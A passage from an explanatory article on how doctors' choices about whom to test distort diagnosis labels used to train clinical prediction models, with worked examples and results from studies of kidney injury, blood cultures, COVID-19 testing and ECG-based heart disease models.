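Real errors are usually correlated, because the cause of the first error is often still present at the second test. El-Khoury and colleagues list bilirubin, glucose and certain drugs among the substances that can interfere with creatinine measurements, and a patient with jaundice has high bilirubin day after day. In the extreme case, the same 5% of healthy people test falsely positive every time and nobody else ever does, so ten tests produce no more false labels than one. Most tests fall between this extreme and full independence. If 2% of healthy people have a permanent interference and the remaining errors are independent, about 28% of healthy people will get at least one false positive in ten tests.

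The definition of kidney injury depends on a change in creatinine between tests, so steady interference largely cancels out but random variation does not. A person's creatinine naturally varies by about 4.5% around its usual level, and laboratory error can add another 3%, so the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 7.6%. For someone with a true level of 1.0 mg/dL, a rise of 0.3 is nearly four standard deviations and very unlikely to occur by chance. For someone with chronic kidney disease and a true level of 3.0, the same rise is only 1.3 standard deviations, and about one pair of readings in ten would cross the 0.3 threshold even though the kidneys had not changed.

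El-Khoury and colleagues report that 30.5% of patients with a true creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more received a false diagnosis of acute kidney injury under the 0.3 rule, compared with 2% of patients below that level, and that more measurements led to more false diagnoses. Chronic kidney disease therefore increases both the number of tests and the chance that each comparison is wrong. It is a real risk factor for acute kidney injury, but a model trained on these labels would exaggerate its effect. El-Khoury and colleagues propose requiring a rise of 20% when the baseline is above 1.0 mg/dL, so that the threshold grows with the patient's usual level.

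However, *International Criteria for Acute Kidney Injury* defends including small rises because they are associated with higher mortality and later kidney disease, even after adjustment for age and other illnesses. Some of that association could arise because doctors test sicker patients more often, but it is still a good reason not to discard every small rise as an error.

#### Errors, harmless findings and missed disease

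Repeating a test may expose a false positive, but it will only confirm an overdiagnosed cancer, because the disease is real, though harmless. To deal with overdiagnosis, a team has to change the outcome the model predicts, for example from any cancer to advanced cancer. Otherwise, a model that directs screening to people with high recorded rates could send more of it to people who already get plenty, which would raise their recorded rates again. Paulus and Kent (2020) describe this risk in *Predictably unequal* for affluent communities, where closer scrutiny inflates the rates of some cancers, such as those of the thyroid and breast.

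Extra tests also find disease that matters. *Short Supply-Driven Modifications to Blood Culture Practice and Their Clinical Impact* cites detection rates of 73.2% with one set of blood cultures, 93.9% with two and 96.9% with three. If doctors take three sets from patients who worry them and one from everyone else, many of the additional positives in the first group are correct, and the error is in the second group, where some infected patients are labeled negative.

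A shortage of culture bottles in 2024 gave an unusual view of what happens when testing falls. Two Philadelphia hospitals limited doctors to one set per patient every 24 hours for six months, and Ladines-Lim, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction*, counted the infections on record before, during and after. Their counts work out as follows:

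| Recorded episodes per 1,000 patient-days | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bloodstream infections | 5.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Common skin bacteria, often contaminants | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| All other organisms | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Episodes of skin bacteria, which often contaminate samples, fell by about 43%, and other episodes fell by about 23%. The bottle shortage is unlikely to have reduced serious infections by a quarter, so the hospitals probably missed some. But only the declines in streptococci and in the large group of gram-negative bacteria were both statistically significant and consistent with the visible trend. The overall rate also recovered only partly after the restriction ended, which suggests that something else was changing too.

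A team can imitate this restriction in its own data by reapplying the label rule to only the tests that a lightly monitored patient would have had, such as one creatinine result a day, and counting the positive labels that disappear. If many more disappear among people with diabetes than among others, the frequency of testing accounts for part of the link between diabetes and the label. Plotting positives against the number of tests is less informative, because illness also leads to tests.

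Dividing cases by the number of people tested does not solve the problem either. *Epidemiology of AKI* (Sawhney and Fraser, 2017) examined kidney injury in Grampian, a Scottish region of about 500,000 people. Between 2001 and 2014, the share of residents who had at least one blood test a year rose from 27% to 39%. Cases that met the creatinine criteria rose from 11,269 to 12,923 per million residents, but fell from 41,816 to 33,337 per million people tested. Diagnosis codes for the same condition quadrupled. The rate per resident can rise because doctors test more people, and the rate per person tested can fall because the additional people are healthier, so neither rate shows whether kidney injury became more common.

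### Step 3: Compare testing rates at similar risk

Doctors ought to test sicker groups more, so a difference in testing rates means little until the team has taken risk into account. Undertesting means testing one group less often than another at the same risk of disease. Overall rates can hide it completely. Suppose doctors test 400 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups:

| | High-risk patients tested | Low-risk patients tested | All tested |
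|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40% |
| Group B | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40% |

The overall rates are identical, yet a member of group B is less likely to have the test at either level of risk.

To make such a comparison, the team needs a measure of risk that uses only facts recorded before the decision to test, such as age, the patient's complaint and the first vital signs. The measure should not come from a model trained on the suspect labels, because that model would overstate risk in heavily tested groups and so make the extra testing look justified. A risk score from a study that tested everyone is better, if one exists.

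The team then compares testing rates across the risk factors and other illnesses that might arouse suspicion, across demographic groups, and across sites. Testing may also vary by patients' language. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) set out to compare lactate testing in intensive care by language proficiency, sex and race.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of this kind in emergency care, in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. They used records of 336,824 visits to a Boston hospital, from the public dataset MIMIC-IV, and 541,310 visits to a hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They paired each visit by a Black patient with a visit to the same hospital by a white patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency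 on arrival). This left 94,320 matched visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference in Boston (points) | Difference in Michigan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

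Chang and colleagues calculated these differences before rounding the rates, and all were statistically significant. Matching made them much smaller. In Boston, the gap for complete blood counts was 9.1 percentage points before matching, partly because the white patients were older and arrived with more urgent problems. White patients were more likely to have a troponin test before matching but less likely afterwards. Comparing only the raw rates would therefore have greatly overstated the gap for blood counts and given the wrong direction for troponin.

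The remaining differences are small. White patients in Boston were about 1.08 times as likely as Black patients to have a blood culture. If the same ratio held among patients who really had an infection, White patients' infections would be recorded about 8% more often. By contrast, rates of scanning for blood clots differed about fivefold between hospitals. Chang and colleagues argue that even small differences could have wide effects, because doctors use these tests for so many diagnoses.

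The study cannot show whether white patients had too many blood counts or Black patients too few. It did not match patients on their other illnesses, so the higher rate of troponin tests among Black patients might reflect known coronary risk factors, or doctors' suspicion of such factors. Triage scores may also be biased, and matching on a biased score can conceal unequal treatment, but the results were similar when Chang and colleagues left the score out of the matching. In Boston, the matching kept only 51% of visits by Black patients and 19% of those by white patients, and it probably excluded patients with unusual complaints.

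In any comparison of decision rates, a relevant fact that doctors could see but the dataset lacks can create a difference or hide one. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls this omitted-variable bias. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024) excluded 45 papers from their review, *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, because those papers showed differences between groups without evidence that bias had caused them.

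### Step 4: Compare yields, with caution

Comparing test yields between groups seems to show whether doctors used different standards for testing them, even if the team doesn't know everything the doctors knew. If doctors demand stronger grounds before they test one group, that group's tests should come back positive more often. Economists call this comparison an outcome test, and Gary Becker proposed it as a way to detect discrimination, for example in lending.

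Comparing yields between groups can still give the wrong answer. Suppose doctors test everyone whose risk of a disease is 10% or more, whichever group they belong to. Half the tested members of group A have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, so the yield is 30%. In group B, half have a 10% risk and half have a 20% risk, so the yield is 15%. Someone who saw only the yields would conclude that doctors held group A to a stricter standard and were undertesting it, although doctors applied the same rule to both groups.

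Equal yields can be just as misleading. If doctors tested members of group B only when their risk was at least 30%, and everyone they tested had a risk of exactly 30%, group B's yield would also be 30%. It would match group A's even though doctors left members of group B untested at risks that would have led to a test in group A.

Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The yield is an average over everyone above the threshold, but whether the threshold is fair depends on the patients who only just qualify. Comparisons between hospitals need the same caution, since a low yield can come from a lower threshold or from a population with few high-risk patients.

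Threshold tests try to estimate the threshold itself. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed the method and applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, where they found that outcome tests could mislead in practice. Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, adapted it to medicine. The model assumes that each person has some risk p of disease, given what others can observe about them, and has a test if p is above a threshold z. For each group in each place, two quantities follow:

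share tested = P(p > z)

yield = average of p among people with p > z

The method estimates the thresholds and risk distributions that together best reproduce the numbers of tests and positive results in the data.

Pierson used data on COVID-19 tests in Indiana up to August 2020 to estimate the level of risk at which people were tested. The estimated thresholds were generally higher for Black and Hispanic residents than for white residents of the same county, which suggests that these groups had to be at greater risk before they got a test. The share of tests that came back positive was also higher for these groups, but less consistently. The typical county had ethnicity on record for only about half of tests and cases, but the conclusion held when Pierson processed the data in three different ways.

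The result depends on assumptions that cannot be fully checked against the data. Suppose doctors test 20% of a group and 30% of the tests are positive. As the examples above show, a threshold of either 10% or 30% could produce that yield. For each group in a county, Pierson's model has three unknowns (the threshold and two numbers that describe the spread of risk) but only two observed quantities (the share tested and the yield). The estimate therefore also relies on assuming that risks follow a curve of a particular shape and that some values are more plausible than others before the data are considered. If the real spread has a different shape, the estimated threshold can be wrong.

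The model also assumes that everyone above the threshold is tested and no one below it is. But doctors disagree and misjudge risk. If they recognise heart attacks less reliably in women, they will fail to test some high-risk women whatever threshold they intend to apply. In Indiana, the estimated threshold probably also reflects how easily people could reach a testing site. A threshold test is therefore most useful as a check on the matched comparison in Step 3, and agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone.

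A simpler check compares yields only among the tested patients with the lowest measured risk. In the first example, these patients have a yield of 10% in both groups, which correctly points to a single rule. The check is only as good as the measure of risk, because a patient who looks low-risk in the data may have had a symptom that only the doctor saw.

### The table to have before training

By this point a team should be able to fill in a table like the one below for each band of measured risk. The hypothetical numbers describe 10,000 hospital patients in one band. The label is acute kidney injury, and "tested" means that a patient had at least two creatinine results close enough together to compare.

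| Group | Patients | Tested | Tests per tested patient | Yield (patients) | Positive | Negative after testing | Negative without testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 2,000 | 80% | 6 | 15% | 240 | 1,360 | 400 |
| No diabetes | 8,000 | 40% | 3 | 10% | 320 | 2,880 | 4,800 |
| Hospital 1 | 5,000 | 60% | 5 | 11% | 330 | 2,670 | 2,000 |
| Hospital 2 | 5,000 | 36% | 2.3 | 13% | 230 | 1,570 | 3,200 |

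Yield here is the share of tested patients with a positive label. Patients with diabetes have three times the rate of positive labels (12% against 4%), which is the product of twice the testing rate and 1.5 times the yield. The higher yield may reflect more disease, but these patients also had twice as many tests each, so the team should see how much of the difference remains after the thinning check in Step 2. The last column counts the negative labels given without a test: 400 of 1,760 among patients with diabetes, and 4,800 of 7,680 among the rest.

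## Deciding how to label untested patients

In the hypothetical hospital described above, 5,200 of the 10,000 patients never had the two creatinine tests that could reveal acute kidney injury. The team has to decide what to do with them before it trains a model. It can count them as healthy, leave them out, keep them as patients whose status is unknown, or predict a different outcome that enters the record whether or not anyone orders the test. Each choice makes the model estimate a different quantity:

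| Choice | What the model estimates | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count untested patients as healthy | Chance of having the test and being positive | 12% | 4% |
| Leave them out | Chance that a tested patient is positive | 15% | 10% |
| Treat them as unlabelled | Chance of disease, given an assumption about the untested | 12% to 32% | 4% to 64% |
| Predict another outcome | Chance of that outcome, such as death within 90 days | Needs other data | Needs other data |

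The ranges run from no untested patient having kidney injury to all of them having it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, point out that ruling out either extreme requires outside knowledge. If the team assumes that doctors tested the sicker patients within each group, the true rates lie between 12% and 15% with diabetes and between 4% and 10% without it. Even then, diabetes might raise the risk by a fifth or almost quadruple it.

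### Counting untested patients as healthy

When researchers label untested patients as negative instead of excluding them, they usually do so because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to anyone else. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang and colleagues work out when this labeling harms a model.

They use the term disparate censorship for any difference between two groups' overall testing rates, because a missing test hides, or censors, the true label. Their formal definition of undertesting compares the groups at each level of risk. Let P₀(T = 1 | r) and P₁(T = 1 | r) be the testing rates in groups 0 and 1 among patients with risk r. Doctors undertest group 1 relative to group 0 if

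∫ max(0, P₀(T = 1 | r) − P₁(T = 1 | r)) dr > 0.

The integral adds up every shortfall in group 1's testing and leaves out surpluses, so extra tests for low-risk members of the group do not offset missing tests for high-risk members. Undertesting makes labels wrong only when some untested patients are ill, because a healthy patient's label is 0 with or without a test.

#### Why the ranking can survive

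The earlier formula for a recorded diagnosis also applies to patients with particular characteristics x, such as their age and symptoms:

P(recorded | x) = P(Y = 1 | x) × P(T = 1 | Y = 1, x).

If an ill patient's chance of being tested rises with the true risk, the product of the two still ranks patients correctly. Suppose three groups of patients have true risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and doctors test 25%, 50% and 75% of the ill patients in each group, respectively. The model estimates their risks at 2.5%, 10% and 30%, which keeps the groups in the right order.

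All three absolute risk estimates are still too low, and the highest is 12 times the lowest when it should be 4 times. A clinic that treated everyone with an estimated risk above 15% would not treat the patients whose true risk is 20%.

Diagnostic suspicion often produces this favourable pattern, because the patients who worry doctors most tend to be at the highest risk. But the pattern has to hold for every kind of patient, not just on average. For example, a patient with diabetes and mild symptoms might have a 10% risk, while one with no known risk factors but worse symptoms has a 15% risk. If doctors test 80% of ill patients like the first and 40% of ill patients like the second, the model estimates their risks at 8% and 6%. It therefore ranks them in the wrong order and overlooks the same kind of patient that doctors do. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate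 Moral Hazard and Error?*, warned that algorithms trained on badly measured health data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

#### When undertesting one group does damage

Chang and colleagues ask when undertesting makes a model less accurate for one group than for another. They compare the AUC within each group. To measure ranking across groups, they use the probability that an ill member of one group gets a higher score than a healthy member of the other.

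If the two groups have the same mix of characteristics, and the same characteristics mean the same risk in both, undertesting causes no gap in accuracy between them. Nothing in the data distinguishes the groups, so the model treats them alike. The model may still be less accurate for everyone.

More often the groups differ in their characteristics. For instance, high blood pressure may be more common in one group, even though a given blood pressure carries the same risk in both. Chang and colleagues prove that in this setting the gap shrinks to zero, given enough data, if doctors test the higher-risk group at least as readily as the lower-risk group, or if none of the untested patients are ill.

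The reason lies in the patients whose risk is high enough for a test in one group but not in the other. Within this band, the share of patients who belong to the high-risk group rises with risk. If doctors undertest the low-risk group, the share of missed cases falls as risk rises, and the ranking stays correct. If they undertest the high-risk group, the share of missed cases rises with risk, and the labels make the highest-risk patients in the band look safer than they are.

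The same characteristics can also mean different things in different groups, as when women and men with heart attacks have different symptoms. Suppose each patient is a point on a chart with one symptom on each axis. One line separates ill patients from healthy ones, and another separates patients whom doctors test from those they don't. Chang and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero if the two lines are parallel within each group, which happens when doctors give the symptoms the same relative weights in deciding whom to test as the symptoms have in determining who is ill. Doctors may then test too few patients and miss many cases, but the cases they miss are the mildest. If doctors base their decisions mainly on chest pain, and the disease mainly causes breathlessness in one group, the lines cross and doctors miss some of that group's clearest cases.

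#### The simulation

Chang and colleagues then simulated patients with ten characteristics, from which they calculated a score. Everyone with a score above 5 was ill. Doctors tested everyone above a threshold and 5% of the rest, so a threshold of 5 missed no ill patients and a threshold of 7 missed many. For each combination of thresholds, the researchers trained 100 models on 2,000 patients each, labeled untested patients as healthy, and scored the predictions against true disease status in 20,000 new patients.

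| Groups with the strict threshold of 7 | Wrong labels, low-risk group | Wrong labels, high-risk group | AUC, low-risk group | AUC, high-risk group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.007 |
| Low-risk group only | 26% | 0% | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.010 |
| High-risk group only | 0% | 68% | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.050 |
| Both | 26% | 68% | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.019 |

When doctors undertested only the low-risk group, they missed nearly all of its ill members, but the gap in AUC was at most 0.01. When they undertested only the high-risk group, the gap in AUC widened to 0.05. AUC fell in both groups, and it fell most in the low-risk group, even though all of that group's labels were correct. The gap in ranking across groups grew from 0.04 to 0.17, compared with 0.06 when they undertested only the low-risk group.

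This comparison is not quite fair, because the high-risk group has more ill people to miss. With milder thresholds, which mislabeled 15% to 38% of the high-risk group, the gap was only 0.008 to 0.014. Using a strict threshold in both groups is more informative. The data then contain even more wrong labels than when doctors undertest only the high-risk group, but both AUCs are much higher. With one threshold for everyone, testing again rises with risk, so this pattern matters as well as the number of missed cases.

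Chang and colleagues also rotated the line between illness and health in one group so that it was no longer parallel to the testing line. With four of the ten characteristics fully rotated, that group's AUC was 0.84 under the most generous testing threshold and 0.71 under the strictest. Even without rotation, its AUC under the strictest threshold was 0.83, compared with 0.98 in the other group. According to the proof, there is no gap in that case if there is enough data, but 2,000 patients were too few.

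#### How strict the assumptions are

The proofs assume perfect separability: a patient's recorded characteristics fully determine whether the patient is ill, so a perfect model would have an AUC of 1 in every group. Real diseases are rarely so predictable. Balachandar and colleagues' breast cancer model had an AUC of 0.63, about the same as established models that use similar information. Without separability, testing that rises with risk still preserves the ranking of patients, but the accuracy of even a perfect model can differ between groups.

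In their proofs, Chang and colleagues also assume that, apart from a few random tests, doctors decide whom to test by applying a fixed threshold to the same score that determines the disease. For groups with different characteristics, they also assume bell-shaped distributions of risk. They expect these assumptions to hold partly in practice, but say the extent is unclear.

They compared hospital data from 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV. Testing was unequal, but the data don't establish whether Black patients were undertested. White patients had significantly higher rates for seven of nine tests, including metabolic panels (71.3% vs. 63.7%), complete blood counts (73.7% vs. 68.2%), blood cultures (15.2% vs. 13.0%) and arterial blood gases (13.8% vs. 10.4%). Rates did not differ significantly for troponin or D-dimer, a test for blood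 clots.

Chang and colleagues did not adjust these rates for risk. A later comparison of matched emergency visits at the same hospital found a gap of only 1.5 percentage points for metabolic panels, so much of the raw difference may reflect differences in age and urgency. To know whether its labels will distort the ranking, a team needs the matched figures and must know which group is at higher risk.

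### Leaving untested patients out

If the team drops untested patients, the model estimates P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1), the chance that a tested patient with characteristics x is positive. This is the right quantity for predicting the results of tests that doctors have already ordered. It also equals the risk for all patients with characteristics x if doctors choose whom to test using only the information in x, because the tested patients are then a representative sample of that group.

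Doctors usually know things about their patients that the dataset doesn't contain, and this knowledge can influence whom they test. Balachandar and colleagues show the effect in 54,746 women aged 45 or under from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers. Routine invitations to breast screening in the UK start at 50, so a woman who has a mammogram earlier often has a special reason for it. Among the tested women, the cancer rate rose with age and then fell, although the true risk keeps rising. A model trained only on those women would learn the false decline.

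#### Disease that the model cannot see

The damage can go further and reverse a ranking, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* for models that take electrocardiograms (ECGs) as input. They consider a disease with two forms. The visible form affects the ECG, so its probability depends on the tracing x. The invisible form leaves no sign on the ECG and affects the same share π of patients whatever their tracing. Doctors can still suspect it from pain or blood tests, which are not inputs to the model.

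Let a(x) be the chance that doctors test a patient who has tracing x and the invisible form, and let b(x) be the chance for a patient with the same tracing but without that form. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of the invisible form:

odds among the tested = π/(1 − π) × a(x)/b(x)

odds among the untested = π/(1 − π) × (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x))

When the tracing looks normal, doctors rarely test unless they have another reason for concern. This makes b(x) small and a(x)/b(x) large, so disease that the tracing doesn't show is common among the few tested patients with normal tracings. When the tracing looks alarming, doctors test almost everyone and the ratio is close to 1.

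A hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal tracings and 1,000 with abnormal ones shows the size of the effect. In each set, 100 patients have the invisible form. Another 40 patients with normal tracings and 300 with abnormal ones have the visible form. Doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal tracings. Among patients with normal tracings, they test 90% of those with the invisible form and 5% of the rest.

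| Patients with the disease | Normal tracing | Abnormal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Tested | 92 of 135 (68%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Untested | 48 of 865 (6%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG signals a higher risk than an abnormal one. Although true of those patients, this is badly wrong for untested patients. Being tested is a collider, since it depends on both the ECG result and symptoms hidden from the model.

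Schubert and colleagues checked the argument in a simulation. They calculated the best possible predictions for tested patients directly from the known probabilities, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure. They first made the invisible form 70% of cases and varied the testing policy from random to fully targeted. Among untested patients, the AUC fell below 0.5 a little past the midpoint between the two policies and reached 0.38 under fully targeted testing. They then kept testing fully targeted and varied the share of invisible cases, and the AUC fell below 0.5 once that share reached 35% to 40%. Neither targeted testing nor invisible disease reversed the ranking on its own. A score for the visible form alone stayed informative throughout. Weighting the tested patients by their ECG findings did not help.

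#### Results from two hospitals

The real disease in the study is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm it by catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the arteries of the heart. Schubert and colleagues took records from an American emergency department and separated 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation within ten days from 65,854 visits that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

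Schubert and colleagues trained three large ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict revascularisation, in which doctors reopen or bypass a blocked artery. Among these patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. For patients who were not catheterised, they used major cardiac events within 30 days, such as heart damage or death, as the outcome. The AUCs were then 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. For deaths alone, the AUCs were 0.387 to 0.442.

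In a further experiment, Schubert and colleagues varied the label. They used a dataset from Chongqing, China, in which doctors had examined the coronary arteries of all 18,909 patients and recorded which form of the disease each one had. They trained a separate model for each form, then applied the models to the American patients.

| What the model learned to predict | Revascularisation, catheterised patients | 30-day events, catheterised patients | 30-day events, untested patients |
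|---|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG sign | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that sign | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

Unstable angina is a shortage of blood to the heart without detectable damage, and the ECG can look normal. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of unstable-angina scores had a major event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. The blocked-artery model correctly gave higher scores to patients at higher risk, with events rising from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome combined the two patterns, and events were most common among patients with the lowest and highest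 scores. About 70% of its positive training labels were unstable angina.

A team that judged these models only on revascularisation in catheterised patients would have picked the broad model, which was nearly useless for untested patients.

#### What later events can and cannot prove

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that 30-day events are an imperfect proxy for missed disease. Some patients with a missed coronary syndrome have no event within a month, and other patients have events for different reasons. A major event followed 12.7% of untested visits, but some of those patients may have been too frail for catheterisation rather than overlooked. An ECG model could predict the decline of frail patients without being any better at finding blocked arteries.

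Changing the outcome also accounts for part of the reversal. Even among catheterised patients, the unstable-angina model had an AUC of only 0.402 for 30-day events. The definition of unstable angina may contribute too. Patients with heart attacks count as negatives for this label, so the model can learn to give low scores to tracings typical of a heart attack.

Neither objection refutes the main finding. The label for the three American models was revascularisation, which doctors perform for both heart attacks and angina, and those models also ranked untested patients worse than chance. But the experiment can't show how much of the failure comes from hidden reasons for testing and how much comes from comparing revascularisation with a different outcome.

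### Treating untested patients as unlabelled

A team can also leave untested patients unlabelled. Positive-unlabelled learning does this by treating recorded cases as known positives and everyone else as a mixture of healthy people and unrecorded cases. The model can then estimate the true risk, but only with an assumption about how cases get recorded.

The standard assumption is that recorded cases are a random sample of all cases. If doctors find half of all kidney injuries, for example, the correction doubles every estimate. In the hypothetical hospital, the estimated risk rises from 12% to 24% for people with diabetes and from 4% to 8% for people without it. This may correct the overall rate, but people with diabetes still appear to have three times the risk, because the assumption rules out the unequal testing that the team is trying to correct for.

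In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) could directly check the assumption that recorded cases are a random sample of all cases, because UK Biobank took blood from every participant on joining, whether or not a doctor saw a need for it. They compared the results with earlier medical records for 186,449 participants, and used the records to predict which people with diabetes-range blood sugar already had a recorded diagnosis. In the tenth of people with the lowest predicted chance, 20% had one, compared with 98% in the highest tenth. Some of this difference arises because people get more care after a diagnosis, but recorded cases are clearly not a random sample.

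More flexible methods, such as the one in Chang and Wiens's *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), let the chance of a test vary between patients, but they need information from outside the records or stronger assumptions about testing. When Balachandar and colleagues set their model to assume that about 2% of the women would develop breast cancer over the study period, the false decline with age disappeared. Higher predicted risk also went with more cancer diagnoses among the women without a mammogram who came back for a later visit. In that group, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth.

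### Choosing an outcome that does not depend on the test

The cleanest solution is to label patients using a measurement that everyone has had. Jeong and colleagues used UK Biobank blood results to test how much worse a model performs without one. Among people whose results were in the disease range, 19% of those with diabetes, 32% of those with chronic kidney disease and 62% of those with anaemia had no record of the condition.

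The researchers then trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results. Each model picked out the 10% of people without a diagnosis who most needed a test. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than those trained on blood results. Finding one case of anaemia took 15 tests with the models trained on diagnoses, 11 with those trained on blood results and 33 with random testing.

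A blood result is also an imperfect label. Of the people with anaemia-range results who remained undiagnosed at a repeat visit some years later, only 26% were still in the anaemia range. Labels from a single measurement therefore include many short-lived or borderline abnormalities. But when Jeong and colleagues counted only more severe anaemia, the models trained on recorded diagnoses did even worse, finding 48% fewer cases.

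#### Later diagnoses

Most hospitals don't test every patient, so teams look at what happened to patients afterwards. This works well when a missed disease soon becomes obvious. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, use strokes in Florida because researchers can identify strokes from later records even if the first doctor missed them. They found that doctors were about twice as likely to miss strokes in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. Labels based only on the first visit would have left out those missed strokes.

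A later diagnosis is a poor label for a disease that can go undiagnosed for years. Among people in UK Biobank who had disease-range results but no diagnosis, 81% of those with diabetes were diagnosed within five years, compared with 55% for kidney disease and 31% for anaemia. Models trained on diagnoses over the next five years did as well as models trained on blood results at finding diabetes, but hardly better than models trained on past diagnoses at finding anaemia. Jeong and colleagues compared anaemia models of one type and found that the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who were anaemic when they joined, because it had learned to predict whose anaemia doctors would eventually record.

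#### Death and complications

Deaths are attractive as an outcome because they enter the record without a diagnostic test. But using death as the label misses disease that causes pain or disability without killing, and it includes deaths from unrelated causes. Counting only deaths from the disease being studied reduces the number of unrelated deaths, but it lets the first doctor's suspicion affect the label again, because the person who fills in the death certificate may rely on diagnoses made during life. Deaths are also rare in many groups of patients, so the model has fewer cases to learn from.

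Extra testing inflates the number of recorded diagnoses, but it can reduce the number of later complications, because patients who are diagnosed get treated. In the earlier example with equal risk, 100 people in each group of 1,000 have the condition, and doctors find 80 cases in one group and 20 in the other. If 30% of untreated patients later have a serious complication and treatment cuts this to 10%, the closely tested group has 14 complications (8 among treated patients and 6 among untreated ones), while the other group has 26. A model trained on complications would rank the closely tested group as safer, although both groups had the same risk of the condition.

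Even an outcome recorded for every patient can measure the care patients receive instead of their illness. For example, Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which an algorithm used health-care spending as a stand-in for medical need, which led to unequal care.

#### Matching the target to the decision

The outcome a model predicts should depend on how doctors will use the prediction. If they use it to decide who gets a test, the target should be disease that the test could find and treatment could help, and the training data should represent people who have not yet had the test. If they use it to decide who needs close observation over the next month, an event within 30 days may be a better target, even though it misses disease that develops more slowly.

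If some patients were measured regardless of whether a doctor suspected disease, a team can count those who tested positive as cases, along with the patients who have a recorded diagnosis. In UK Biobank, models trained on recorded diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than models trained on this combined label. The gain is largest where doctors overlook the most disease, but the method requires a research study or screening programme that covers similar patients.

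The target also has to be something the model's inputs can reveal. In the Chongqing data, where every patient had the same examination, the AUC was 0.908 for the model that identified heart attacks with the classic ECG sign, 0.737 for the one that identified heart attacks without it, and 0.618 for the one that identified unstable angina. A team can use figures like these to spot a poor target before it applies a model to untested patients. A model that uses only ECGs is better suited to predicting a blocked artery than to predicting any acute coronary syndrome. To find unstable angina as well, the team would have to add the symptoms and blood results that made doctors suspect it.

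## Deciding whether test orders and test counts may be predictors

A patient's symptoms and blood results can help a model find disease that an ECG misses. Health records also contain the orders for those tests, and an order can predict illness even when the result is normal, because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. A team therefore has to decide whether its model may use orders as predictors. If the model uses them, doctors' suspicion can affect the model's inputs as well as distort its labels.

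### How an order gets into a model

A team can give a model inputs that describe the presence, frequency or timing of tests without including their results. For example, an input could be whether a patient had a troponin test, how many creatinine tests the patient had in the past year, or how many hours passed between two blood counts.

Test orders can also enter a model that has no columns for them. Most models need a number in every cell, and a patient who never had an albumin test has a blank. A common solution is to fill the blank with the median of other patients' results and add a missing-test indicator, which is 1 for patients without the test and 0 for the rest. This indicator holds the same information as a column for the order, with 1 and 0 swapped.

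Deleting the indicator doesn't always remove that information. Suppose the team has filled 100,000 blank cells with exactly 41.0 g/L. A model built from decision trees, which repeatedly split patients at numerical thresholds, can separate the people at 41.0 from those at 40.9 and 41.1, and so isolate a group of mostly untested patients. Some software leaves the cells blank and lets the model split patients directly on whether a value is missing.

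The earlier example with equal risk shows how badly a test order can mislead. Doctors tested half of the 2,000 people and found half of the 200 cases. Suppose a model's only input is whether the patient had the test. All 100 recorded cases are among the 1,000 tested people, so the model has an AUC of 0.76 against recorded diagnoses, compared with 0.66 for the risk factor. Against true disease status, its AUC is 0.5. The clinic also could not use the model to choose whom to test, because nobody would have had the test yet and everyone would get an estimated risk of zero.

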